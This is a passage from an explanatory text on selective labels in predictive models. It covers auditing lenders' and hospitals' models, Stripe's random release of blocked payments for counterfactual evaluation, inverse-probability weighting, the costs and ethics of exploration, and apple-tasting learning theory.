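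The auditor then looks up a few dozen declined cases in the training table. If they are absent or have a blank outcome, the data have selective labels, and the next checks measure how serious the problem is. If they have an outcome, a person or a program filled it in, and the auditor needs to find out how before continuing, because a refusal stored as a default invalidates every later calculation.

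A third possibility is that the organisation has not kept the declined cases' features either, which makes most of the later checks impossible. Coston and colleagues had this problem with a public dataset on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. It contains nothing about defendants who stayed in jail, so the researchers proceeded without correcting for their absence.

### Counting labels by score band

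The next step is to count how many cases in each score band have a label and put the counts in a table. The scores should come from the model in use at the time of the decision, since a newer model would put the same applicants in different bands. Suppose a bank received 12,000 applications last year. It lends at scores of 0.80 and above but lets loan officers override the model in either direction.

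| Score | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted | Repaid, of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–1.00 | 4,000 | 3,880 | 97% | 95% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 90% | 86% |
| 0.70–0.80 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 88% |
| 0.60–0.70 | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% | Too few to say |
| Below 0.60 | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | No data |

At this bank, the share accepted drops sharply at the cut-off, which the overall share of 56% does not show. If the share were similar in every score band, the score would have had little influence on which labels exist, and the auditor could concentrate on other influences.

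The table also puts limits on the repayment rate for all applicants in each band, without further assumptions. In the top band, the rate is at least 92%, even if every declined applicant there would have defaulted. In the 0.70 to 0.80 band, it could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

### Looking for groups with no overlap

Below 0.60 the bank accepts nobody, so overlap fails, and between 0.60 and 0.70 it nearly fails. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) recommends looking first for violations that follow from the rules of the setting, then checking the data. For a lender, that means reading the credit policy for hard exclusions, such as a minimum income. Collecting more data under the same policy will help, though slowly, where acceptances are merely rare, but it will not produce labels for a group that a rule excludes.

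A score band with some acceptances can still contain groups that the bank never accepts. The bank accepted 5% of applicants between 0.70 and 0.80, but all 100 people it accepted might be existing customers, in which case new customers with the same scores have no chance of acceptance. To find such groups, the auditor can fit a second model that predicts acceptance from all the recorded features, then plot the estimated acceptance probabilities for accepted and declined cases separately.

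Karim (2026), in *Three Routes to One Answer*, recommends reporting that kind of plot, the share of cases outside limits chosen in advance, and the rule for handling those cases. Karim's limits are 0.025 and 0.975. In a study of 1,566 smokers, the estimated probability of quitting ran from 0.044 to 0.759, so nobody fell outside those limits. Karim needs both limits to compare quitters with non-quitters, but a check for selective labels needs only the lower one, because a case that the bank always accepts always gets a label. At an acceptance probability of 0.025, each accepted case has to represent 40 applicants.

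Karim considers even a good plot reassuring but not conclusive, because it reduces many features to one number. A bad plot isn't conclusive either, since a small sample or an overfitted acceptance model can create apparent gaps. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) presents OverRule, a more readable alternative that describes the region of overlap as a set of rules. Its developers tried it on records of opioid and antibiotic prescriptions. An auditor could show rules like these to a loan officer and ask whether they match the bank's practice.

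### Overrides and unrecorded information

Of the 100 applicants whom the officers accepted against the model's advice, 88 repaid, although their scores, between 0.70 and 0.80, predicted about 75. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Perhaps the officers chose the better applicants using information the model lacks, in which case the other 1,900 would probably repay at well below 88%. Or perhaps the model underrates everyone in this score range, and the bank is rejecting profitable applicants. The repayment figures fit both explanations, but the officers' written reasons may help. For example, a note that an employer confirmed a promotion would suggest that the officer used information the model lacks.

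A formal test is possible where outcomes are visible after either decision. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that pairs cases with the same recorded features and swaps the human decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the decision-makers used nothing useful beyond those features, the swapped decisions should be about as accurate as the real ones. The researchers tested doctors' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They could see whether admitted patients needed urgent treatment and whether discharged patients came back.

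The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with more than 7 points on a standard nine-item risk score would have been right 79% of the time, though it would have missed many more of the patients who needed care. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine items, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in 2. The doctors were using information that the score leaves out. So labels that depend on people's decisions may be missing not at random, even if a model is more accurate than the people it replaces.

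A lender cannot run this test on its refusals because they have no outcomes. It can instead test a more detailed judgement about the people it accepted, such as an officer's risk rating. If borrowers with the same features but better ratings repay more often, the officers have information that the model lacks, and they probably used it when refusing people too. Credit limits are less suitable because they may affect repayment, and Alur and colleagues do not cover decisions that influence the outcome.

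Sometimes the missing information was recorded but is unavailable to the model when it makes a prediction. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) calls this runtime confounding. It is the easier situation because an analyst can use the records afterwards to correct for selection. If nobody recorded the information, the analyst can justify only a range for the model's performance. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends stating a limit on how far declined cases may differ from accepted ones with the same features, then reporting the best and worst performance consistent with that limit.

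For example, the bank might assume that the repayment rate of declined applicants is at most equal to that of accepted applicants in the same band, and no more than 20 percentage points lower. The overall repayment rate would then be between 84% and 86% in the 0.80–0.90 band, and between 69% and 88% in the 0.70–0.80 band. If the bank breaks even at 80%, it still can't tell whether the 0.70–0.80 band is worth lending to.

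### Comparing equally good models

Several models may fit the accepted cases equally well but disagree about the declined ones. In the earlier bank example, accepted borrowers had missed at most two payments. The repayment rate was about 95% for those who had missed none, 90% for one and 80% for two. A logistic regression and a decision tree can both reproduce those figures. For an applicant with four missed payments, the regression predicts a 45% chance of repayment, while the tree predicts 80% because it reuses its value for borrowers who missed two.

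Statisticians call models with nearly the same performance a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as the models whose test error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. Their predictions for individual cases can differ a great deal. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions for up to about half of the cases.

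Measuring disagreement between models requires no labels, so an auditor can do it for declined cases. One way is to train about twenty models of different kinds on the accepted cases, keep those whose held-out loss is within 1% of the best, and score the declined applicants with each. The auditor then calculates the share of model pairs that lead to opposite decisions for each applicant. Comparing the probabilities also helps, because estimates of 5% and 70% can both lead to a refusal.

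Some disagreement close to the cut-off is normal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that predictions vary most near decision boundaries, and disproportionately for people in minority groups. Wide disagreement far below the cut-off means that the modeller's choices, rather than the data, are determining the predictions. Agreement is weaker evidence, because twenty logistic regressions without an intercept could all make the same mistake. The models therefore need to be of different kinds.

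Coston and colleagues studied sets of good models under selective labels, but they compared groups of people instead of individual declined applicants. Their method considers models whose loss is below a set limit, such as 1% above an existing model's loss, and searches for those with the smallest and largest gaps between groups. On the Broward County data, they looked for models with a loss within 1% of that of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Across these models, the average predicted risk for Black defendants ranged from 6 percentage points below that for white defendants to 12 points above. COMPAS had a gap of 19 points.

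When labels are selective, deciding which models count as good requires estimating loss across all cases, including the declined ones. Coston and colleagues do this by assuming that labels are missing at random and that overlap holds, so their method is only as reliable as the results of the two preceding checks. Their Commonwealth Bank data covered 7,414 applications, of which 44.9% led to loans, and 2.0% of those loans (fewer than 70) defaulted within five months. The researchers simulated outcomes from a model fitted to the real data so that every applicant had a known outcome. Scoring on funded applicants alone overstated the AUROC of models trained only on funded applicants, and it understated the gap between disadvantaged and other regions for every method they tried.

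### Finding a substitute outcome

The last check is to look for evidence of how declined cases turned out. A refused applicant may borrow from another lender, and a credit bureau may have a record of that loan. An untested patient may have a heart attack the following week. Such a proxy outcome has to be observable without accepting the case. Ideally, it is also observable for accepted cases, so that the auditor can see how closely it follows the real outcome there. Proxies have their own selection problems. Refused applicants who found another lender are those whom that lender considered creditworthy, and the terms of the loan were probably different.

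Schubert and colleagues made this check in their study of ECG models. The study had 2,157 catheterised patients and 42,671 untested emergency patients, who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test within ten days. The models' AUROC was at least 0.740 among the catheterised patients but below 0.48, worse than guessing, among the untested ones. The proxy, major adverse cardiac events within 30 days, followed 12.7% of the untested patients' visits, so events were common enough for a model to predict.

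### How a normal ECG comes to look risky

Bayes' rule explains how a ranking can reverse. In its odds form, the odds of a disease after learning a new fact are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: how likely the fact is with the disease, divided by how likely it is without it. Here the new fact is that a doctor ordered the test. Let π be the share of patients with disease that the ECG cannot detect. For patients with a given ECG, let a be the chance of testing if they have this hidden disease and b the chance if they don't. Then:

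Odds of hidden disease among the tested = π/(1 − π) × a/b

Odds of hidden disease among the untested = π/(1 − π) × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

In the main simulation, 70% of all disease is hidden from the ECG, which makes π about 32% and the starting odds 0.47. When the ECG is most reassuring, doctors test mainly because of symptoms or blood results, so a is 81.5% and b is only 13.5%. The ratio a/b is about 6, which raises the odds among tested patients to 2.8, or a 74% chance of hidden disease. For untested patients, the corresponding ratio is 0.21, which lowers the chance to 9%. When the ECG is most alarming, doctors test 90% of patients whatever their symptoms, so a equals b and the chance of hidden disease stays at 32% in both groups.

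Disease that the ECG can detect adds a little to the risk for a reassuring ECG and much more for an alarming one. The total risks are as follows:

| | Most reassuring ECG | Most alarming ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rank the reassuring ECG as the riskier of the two, but among untested patients it indicates the lower risk.

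Schubert and colleagues varied how strongly testing depended on the ECG and the patient's other signs, from random testing to the policy above. The AUROC among untested patients dropped below 0.5 a little past halfway between the two and reached 0.38 under the full policy. Under that policy, it fell below 0.5 once hidden disease made up 35–40% of all disease. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease caused the reversal by itself.

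Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones left the AUROC unchanged at 0.378 when the weights used the ECG alone. Weights that also used the symptoms raised it to 0.638. An analyst can calculate those weights only if somebody recorded the symptoms.

### Which diagnosis the model learns

If this explanation is right, performance should drop less among untested patients when models learn diagnoses visible on an ECG. Schubert and colleagues tested this with a second dataset from Chongqing, China, in which every patient had undergone angiography. They trained separate models for several diagnoses and applied them to the emergency patients from the first dataset. STEMI is a heart attack defined by a characteristic ECG change, and NSTEMI is one without that change. Occlusion means a suddenly blocked coronary artery. Unstable angina is a shortage of blood to the heart without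 detectable muscle death, and the ECG is often normal. The table gives AUROCs.

| Diagnosis learned | Same diagnosis, Chongqing | Artery procedure, catheterised emergency patients | Cardiac event, untested emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| STEMI, NSTEMI or unstable angina | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.517 |

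Anyone choosing among these models by their results on catheterised emergency patients would have picked the combined diagnosis model, which was almost useless for untested patients. The researchers also divided the untested patients into tenths by each model's score. From the lowest tenth to the highest, the rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% to 30.5% for the occlusion model and fell from 34.3% to 5.7% for the unstable angina model. For the combined diagnosis model, the rate was high at both ends and low in the middle, as one would expect from a model that had learned both patterns.

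The main objection is that a cardiac event within 30 days is an imperfect proxy for the diagnosis. Many patients with a missed diagnosis have no event in that time, and some events have other causes, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge. A bias in the proxy could push the AUROC below 0.5, though noise alone would not. Doctors may avoid catheterising patients who are very frail or gravely ill with something else. Those patients die more often, and a model trained to predict who gets a stent might well give them low scores. The three original models did tend to give lower scores to patients who died, with AUROCs for death between 0.387 and 0.442.

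Two results suggest that frailty is not the whole explanation. When the researchers restricted the proxy to events with raised troponin, a blood marker of heart-muscle damage, all three models still scored below 0.5, though one was barely below at 0.497. The occlusion and STEMI models also ranked the same patients' events in the right order, so the ECGs did contain usable information about them. But troponin can rise in other severe illnesses too, and we cannot tell from the study how much of the reversal comes from the doctors' choice of whom to test. Angiography on a random sample of the untested patients would answer that, but it would put many people through an invasive procedure they do not need.

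## Letting a random share of declined cases through

Checking a classifier can reveal which labels are missing, but where the outcome depends on the decision, obtaining those labels requires exploration, which means accepting some cases the model would decline in order to learn their outcomes. The simplest way to explore is to accept a small random share of would-be declines. Labels are then missing at random, because chance alone determines which of these cases are accepted, and overlap holds, because every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. The operator sets the odds, so it knows each acceptance probability exactly.

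### Stripe's second model

Stripe processes online payments for other businesses and blocks those that look fraudulent. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat described a fraud model that the company trained at the end of 2013 on payments from January to September and tested on payments from October. Stripe left out November and December because cardholders can take two months to notice and dispute a fraud. The model did well, and Stripe began blocking every payment with a score above 50.

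A year later, Stripe trained a new model with the same features and algorithm on more recent data. It did much worse on the test data and then did badly in production. The first model had spent the year blocking fraud, so the second had far fewer confirmed frauds to learn from. Those that remained were unusual, because they were the ones the first model had missed. Manapat says that fraudsters also adapt, but that this was not the reason for so large a drop. In the abstract for an earlier talk with the same title, he warns that a new model trained on such data will be biased towards detecting this residual fraud. It may be poor at recognising the frauds that the previous model used to stop.

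If a merchant complained that the model was blocking good customers, Stripe also couldn't tell how often that happened or what would change if it raised the threshold to 70. To evaluate the model, retrain it or change the threshold, Stripe needed to estimate what its payments would have looked like if it had blocked nothing.

### A flat 5% release

The basic remedy is to let through 5% of the payments that the model would block, chosen at random. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures for a million payments:

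| Score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Legitimate | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Precision is the share of payments scored above 50 that are fraudulent. Estimated from the released sample, it is 4,000/5,000, or 80%. Recall is the share of all fraud that scores above 50. Each released payment represents 20, so the 4,000 frauds among them represent 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds below the threshold gives 90,000, so recall is 80,000/90,000, or 89%. Using the raw counts without adjusting for the sampling would give 4,000/14,000, or 29%, and might lead someone to scrap a good model.

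Both estimates have small standard errors. The precision's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/5,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. The recall's standard error is only 0.07 points, because the estimated 80,000 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so errors in it largely cancel.

The 5% release lets through 4,000 frauds on top of the 10,000 that the model misses anyway, an increase of 40%. A 0.5% release would let through only about 400 and still estimate recall to within half a percentage point, so 5% is more than Stripe needs if it only wants to measure recall. Retraining requires more examples, since Stripe's models use thousands of features and 400 frauds may not cover the many forms that fraud takes.

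### The procedure

The same steps work for loans, payments and most other decisions:

1. Choose the acceptance probabilities. Cases that the model accepts keep a probability of 1, and each would-be decline gets one above zero. It can depend on the score or on any other recorded feature.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each would-be decline, and accept the case if the number is below its probability.
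3. Log the case's identifier, score and acceptance probability, the decision the model would have made and the decision actually taken. The probability has to go into the log at the time, because nobody may be able to reconstruct it after the settings change.
4. Wait for late outcomes, such as disputed payments, to arrive.
5. Weight each labelled case by 1/p, where p is its acceptance probability.
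6. Evaluate the model on the weighted cases. The same log can be used to test any number of other models and thresholds, whereas a conventional A/B test compares only the versions that are running.
7. Retrain on the labelled cases, and continue the lottery under the new model.

The second step fails if someone can overrule the lottery. A loan officer who vetoes the riskiest-looking applicants it picks restores the selection the lottery was meant to remove. Payments have a similar problem that the operator can't fix, because the card's issuing bank must also approve them. According to *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, banks approve only about 84% of online payments. A released payment that the bank refuses has no outcome, so the estimates describe only the payments that banks would approve.

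The operator also has to decide what counts as one case. Someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row, and these attempts are not independent. Manapat solves this by making a single random draw for the whole checkout session and allowing or blocking every attempt in it.

### Why the weights work

Let F be 1 if a payment is fraudulent and 0 if not, let p be its acceptance probability, and let A be 1 if the system accepts it and 0 if not. Inverse-probability weighting estimates the total number of frauds by adding up AF/p over all payments. Blocked payments contribute zero, so the operator doesn't need their outcomes. A payment's expected contribution is p × F/p, which equals F, so the estimate is right on average however bad the model is.

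An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one case. For a fraudulent payment, the variance of AF/p is (1 − p)/p, which is 19 when the acceptance probability p is 5% and 999 when it is 0.1%.

In training, weights are less clearly useful. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, prove that under a regression model for yes-or-no outcomes, the usual unweighted fitting methods need no correction for selection, as long as the choice of cases depends only on what the operator has already observed. That result assumes the model has the right form. Weights help when it doesn't, as in the earlier example of a logistic regression without an intercept, where every applicant would repay but the model gave the declined 90% a 0.7% chance of repaying. Suppose that bank has 1,000 applicants and accepts a random 5% of the 900 it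 would otherwise decline. An unweighted fit raises the estimate for the declined group to 31%, and a weighted fit raises it to 50%, the figure the model would produce if the bank had everyone's outcomes. Most of the improvement comes from having the 45 extra labels, even without weights. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, point out that removing bias almost always adds variance, which may make the model worse overall, and they list the choice between the two as an open problem.

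### Releasing more near the threshold

A flat 5% treats a payment scored 51 like one scored 100. If the model is any good, the first could easily be legitimate and the second is almost certainly fraud. Manapat therefore recommends a falling curve, with a high acceptance probability just above 50, less at 60 and 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. Four accepted payments show how the weights then work:

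| Payment | Score | Acceptance probability | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| B | 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| C | About 60 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| D | 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Fraud |

With the threshold at 50, the model would block C and D, which have a total weight of 9. Fraud accounts for 5 of that, so precision is 5/9, or 56%. All fraud has a weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. If Stripe raised the threshold to 62, the model would block only D, which would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 83%. If Stripe lowered it to 40, precision would be 6/10, or 60%, and recall would be 100%. Stripe can make these comparisons without having used the other two thresholds.

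Manapat suggests using the bootstrap to get error bars. This means drawing as many rows as the table has, with replacement, recalculating the metrics, and repeating the process about 1,000 times. The spread of the results indicates the uncertainty. Stripe intended this method for tables with tens of millions of rows. With only four rows, 32% of the redraws would leave out payment D, which is the only evidence that the model catches anything.

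If the operator wants the best estimate of how many legitimate payments it blocks, and every released fraud costs the same, the release rate should fall gradually as the share of fraud rises. In a score band where a share r of payments is fraudulent, releasing a proportion p adds variance to the estimate in proportion to (1 − r)/p and cost in proportion to rp. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when p is proportional to √((1 − r)/r). An operator that releases 30% of payments in a band where half are fraudulent should therefore release 10% where 90% are and about 3% where 99% are, which is a much flatter curve than one that drops to one in 10,000.

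Another reason not to let the curve fall too far is that it relies on the model's own scores, which may be overconfident. If the model wrongly gives a group of good customers a score of 100, a release rate of one in 10,000 will rarely expose the mistake, because it would release only about two of every 20,000 such payments. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these 20,000 payments are legitimate, the operator needs about 300 releases, all of them fraudulent, which requires a release rate of at least 1.5%.

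### When one case counts for thousands

When Stripe first charted precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the metrics swung wildly. Stripe's curve was so steep that a payment scored 100 could have a weight of 10,000, so the metrics jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Suppose the released payments in the window represent 100,000 would-be blocks, 80,000 of them fraudulent, so estimated precision is 80%. One more legitimate payment with a weight of 1,000 lowers the estimate to 79.2%. If its weight is 10,000 instead, the estimate falls to 72.7%, although the model has not changed.

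A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², shows how much information remains after weighting. A thousand payments with a weight of 20 each have an effective size of 1,000. Adding one payment with a weight of 1,000 reduces the effective size to 315, and adding one with a weight of 10,000 instead reduces it to 9. An operator should check the effective size before looking at the metrics.

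Setting a minimum acceptance probability in advance avoids the problem but increases losses among the highest-scoring payments. Alternatively, an analyst can cap the weights after the data are collected. A cap makes the estimate less variable but biases it, because the capped payments then count for fewer cases than they represent. A longer window also helps, but it mixes in older fraud patterns.

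### Setting the budget

Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately lets through $10,000 of fraud a month. How much the team can learn on that budget depends on the average cost of a release. When someone uses a stolen card online, the merchant usually bears the loss and also pays the bank a fee. According to the Microsoft paper, overhead adds 94 cents to every dollar of fraud, so a fraudulent $100 purchase costs about $194. If a legitimate $100 purchase earns $20, and 80% of the purchases the model would block are fraudulent, the average release costs 0.8 × $194 − 0.2 × $20, or about $151.

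The number of releases depends on the margin of error. For an estimated share r and a 95% margin of ±d, it is 1.96² × r(1 − r)/d². At a flat release rate, estimating a precision of about 80% takes the following:

| Margin of error | Releases needed | Cost | Time at $10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | $9,400 | 1 month |
| ±5 points | 246 | $37,000 | 4 months |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | $232,000 | 2 years |

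Halving the margin of error requires four times as many releases. These numbers are enough for a single precision estimate covering all the cases the model would have blocked. An operator who wants separate estimates for new customers, or for each country, needs about that many releases in every group.

A small business may have too few blocked payments to learn much from releasing a random share, even if it can afford the fraud losses. Stripe's *How we built it* gives a fraud rate of about one in 1,000 payments and reports that the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. At those rates, a business with a million payments a year would block at most about 2,000. Releasing 5% of them at random would yield about 100 labels, enough to estimate the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent to within about 10 percentage points.

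Letting through loan applicants near the cut-off costs less than letting through suspected fraud. The bank in the earlier audit example declined 1,900 applicants who scored between 0.70 and 0.80. Say it earns $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $8,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. If it accepts one in eight of these applicants at random, it makes about 240 extra loans. It loses about $120,000 on them if 75% repay, and gains the same amount if 85% do. At 85%, the 95% interval for the repayment rate would run from just above 80% to just below 90%, and accepting the whole segment would earn the bank about $950,000 a year. The average loss per loan rises quickly at lower scores, reaching $3,500 in a segment where 45% repay.

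Labels describe past cases, so the sample must be larger if the error rate could have risen since then. Deng gives log δ / log(1 − (α − ρ)) as the size of the smallest error-free sample that can show an automatic action's error rate to be below a limit α, where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion and ρ is the most that the error rate could have risen since the labelled cases arrived. To show that at most 5% of blocked payments are legitimate, with δ at 5%, an operator needs 59 error-free cases if nothing has changed and 119 if the error rate could have risen by 2.5 points. If it could have risen by 5 points, no number of old cases is enough.

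Where labels exist but are hidden, the random audits described earlier can replace releases. The Microsoft paper says a manual review costs $3 to $20, compared with $151 for a release, although analysts can be wrong. Deng simulated such audits on a public dataset of online payments, with labels arriving three days late. Analysts also reviewed any payment that the system did not yet have enough evidence to handle automatically. At audit rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, analysts had to review 27.0%, 23.2%, 29.5% and 37.6% of all payments, respectively. The workload was lowest at 10% because auditing only 5% produced less evidence and so left more payments for analysts to decide, while at higher rates the extra audits added more work than they saved.

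### Control groups in payment systems

Tax and colleagues, who worked at the travel site Booking.com, describe control groups as a common solution in e-commerce, in which a company approves a fixed percentage of all transactions, whatever the model's score. This lets through the same share of the transactions the model would block as a lottery among only those transactions at the same rate. The control group is a fair sample of all transactions, so it needs no weights, but an analyst who uses it alone discards the labels of all other accepted payments.

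The Visa patent *Software and methods for risk and fraud mitigation* (Li, Brocoum and Bayer, 2014) uses a control group to test individual fraud rules, such as one that declines payments from a particular country. The system authorises a random set of payments without applying the rules, counts how many each rule would have declined, and later checks how many of those led to a chargeback. In the patent's example, a rule would have declined 24 payments, of which 6 (25%) were fraudulent. This is below the example's cut-off of 30%, so the system switches the rule off. But with only 24 payments, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 45%, so a rule this close to the cut-off needs a larger sample. The system also samples each market segment in proportion to its size, which keeps the control group representative but may leave too few cases from a small segment for a separate estimate.

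Little public evidence shows how many companies do this today, and those that do have good reason not to disclose it. Maplecode's *Card Fraud Models* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, calls approving a small random sample of would-be declines the standard remedy, but gives no figures. For companies that find this unacceptable, it suggests recording what the model would have done at other thresholds. Such records are useful for later analysis but contain no new outcomes. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* reports that Stripe now uses proprietary techniques to estimate what would have happened to blocked payments, so it is unclear whether Stripe still lets any through.

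Insurers seem to be further behind. According to Revelas and colleagues, insurers typically investigate only the claims with the highest fraud scores. An insurer can do the equivalent of a random release by investigating a few claims that look innocent. Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. In their simulations, models trained under the usual practice could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, while those trained under the randomised version appeared to learn it.

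### Harm from a release

A lottery harms people who did not agree to it. When a payment processor releases a fraudulent payment, the merchant loses the goods, and the cardholder must notice and dispute the charge. Unless the processor reimburses them, merchants bear the cost of collecting its data. They may also lose other sales. Microsoft found that when the fraud rate of its payments rose by one percentage point, banks' approval rate fell by about 15 points, because they began to refuse good customers too. In Manapat's invented figures, the 5% release raises the fraud rate among accepted payments from 1.1% to 1.5%, which would lower bank approvals by over six points at Microsoft's ratio. Real fraud rates are much lower and the ratio comes from one company, but the losses from refused sales could easily exceed the value of the stolen goods.

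Blocking every payment above the threshold also does harm, though nobody records it. In the same figures, the 1,000 legitimate payments in the released sample imply that there are 20,000 good customers above the threshold. ByteByteGo mentions a survey in which 33% of consumers said they would stop shopping at a business after one false decline. If the release leads to a better threshold, some of the good customers above the current one benefit every month afterwards.

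A lottery among declined applicants can only turn refusals into acceptances, so nobody does worse than under the model alone. Some people object that it is unfair to accept one applicant and refuse another with identical features, but both have the same chance of being accepted. A cut-off that separates a score of 0.799 from one of 0.801 is hardly less arbitrary.

That defence holds only if acceptance is good for the applicant, and a loan may not be. A borrower who defaults can end up with debt-collection costs, a damaged credit record or the loss of a car. If a bank lends at random in a segment where 45% repay, 55 of every 100 borrowers it accepts will default. The bank can confine the lottery to applicants near the cut-off, where fewer would default, but it then learns nothing about the rest. It can offer smaller loans, but whether someone repays $500 is weak evidence of whether they would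 repay $10,000. It can also promise not to pursue borrowers who default, but that may change how many repay. A few lenders have nevertheless made loans at random, and researchers have used the results to test credit models.

Random release is harder to defend in bail cases, because the people at risk include members of the public. A court that released high-risk defendants by lottery would expose possible victims to violence to get better data, and it would decide individual cases by chance. The strongest objection is that the lottery is unnecessary, because analysts can learn from existing differences in how often judges release defendants.

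In medicine, whether it is acceptable to let declined cases through at random depends on the procedure. Withholding a few alerts at random, as Corbin and colleagues did in their simulation, only means that some patients have a blood test they would have had anyway. A hospital could justify random angiography, if at all, only as a clinical trial with the patients' consent. The harm from random investigations also varies. An insurer that looks into an innocent claim annoys a customer, but a child-protection agency that visits a family at random may do lasting damage.

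### Fraudsters who find the gap

Criminals can also exploit random release. According to Manapat, a stolen card number sells for $5 to $20, and a thief who buys a television with it can keep about half the television's price. Suppose the processor releases a flat 5% of the payments it would otherwise block. A thief who uses a $10 card once to buy a $1,000 television then receives 0.05 × $500, or $25, on average, and so makes a profit even if the model recognises every attempt. At that release rate, the attack loses money only on purchases below $400. Releasing only one in 1,000 of the most obvious fraud attempts cuts the average return on the television to 50 cents, which is another reason to lower the release rate as the fraud score rises.

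If the system makes a new 5% draw for each attempt, a thief who tries a card ten times has a 40% chance of getting through at least once. One draw per session reduces this to 5%, but the thief can start another session, so it is safer to make one draw per card or device and keep the result. Tax and colleagues describe fraudsters who modify an attack until it works and then use it more often. A success due to the random draw would mislead them, because the model would still block most later attempts, but they could cause losses before they noticed.

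The Visa system keeps card numbers, devices and addresses already linked to fraud out of its control group. This prevents the most obvious way of exploiting the random releases, but those payments then have an acceptance probability of zero, so no weighting can make the sample represent them. The operator has to leave them out of its precision and recall figures or assume that they are all fraudulent, and a genuine customer linked to fraud by mistake will stay excluded. A limit on the value of released payments removes most of the thief's profit, but it also prevents the operator from learning about the blocked purchases above that limit.

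## Exploring where the model is uncertain

A random release treats cases with the same score alike, even if the operator would learn very little from some of them. Suppose a bank has made 300 loans to one kind of applicant and one to another, and both kinds now get the same score. One more outcome will hardly change the bank's estimate for the first kind but could change its estimate for the second a lot. Guided exploration uses the evidence so far to choose which doubtful cases to accept.

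### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied the basic problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). Apples arrive one at a time, some of them rotten, and a taster has to eat or discard each one. Eating a rotten apple is a mistake and so is discarding a good one, but the taster finds out whether an apple is rotten only by eating it.

Their solution starts from an ordinary learning algorithm designed to see every label. The taster follows its advice, but with probability p eats an apple the algorithm would discard. With full labels, the algorithm would make at most M₊ false accepts and M₋ false declines. Over T apples, the extra tasting adds at most pT rotten ones. The taster also loses about M₋/p good apples, because it takes about 1/p chances to catch each of the algorithm's false declines. The total, pT + M₋/p, is smallest at p = √(M₋/T), where it equals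 2√(TM₋). *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the full guarantee as M₊ + 2√(TM₋) expected mistakes. With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 4, the taster should eat 2% of the apples the algorithm would discard, and the missing labels add at most 400 expected mistakes.

Raman and colleagues then asked how few mistakes any learner could make. They assume that some rule in a known set labels every case correctly, but that the cases may arrive in the worst possible order. As T grows, the expected number of mistakes follows one of three patterns, depending on the set of rules.

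The number of mistakes may stay below a constant. For example, if the taster knows that every variety of apple is good except one, the taster can eat every apple until finding a bad one, then avoid that variety, making only one mistake.

The number of mistakes may grow as the square root of T, the number of apples. Suppose only one variety is good. A taster who always eats or always discards could be wrong nearly every time. A better plan is to discard each variety until it has turned up √T times, then try it once to learn whether it is good. With 10,000 apples, the taster discards the good variety at most 100 times, and at most 100 varieties can turn up often enough to be tried, so there are no more than about 200 mistakes. This limit rises with the number of apples, but the maximum error rate falls from about 2% at 10,000 apples to 0.2% at a million. A lender looking for a few good segments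 among many bad ones faces much the same problem.

It may instead grow in proportion to T, which means that the learner never improves. This happens even with a simple cut-off on a continuous score, because an adversary can always choose a next applicant whose score falls between the highest known to be bad and the lowest known to be good. Seeing every label would not help, so the cause is the worst-case ordering of applicants rather than the selective labels.

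Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order of cases, as a company does when it decides which job applicants to interview first. The number of mistakes can then follow four possible patterns, including a new one in which it grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. The cut-off problem becomes easy because the learner can start with the highest score, work down, and stop at the first failure, making at most one mistake. Real borrowers with good scores sometimes default, however, so a bank would need to see more than one failure before stopping.

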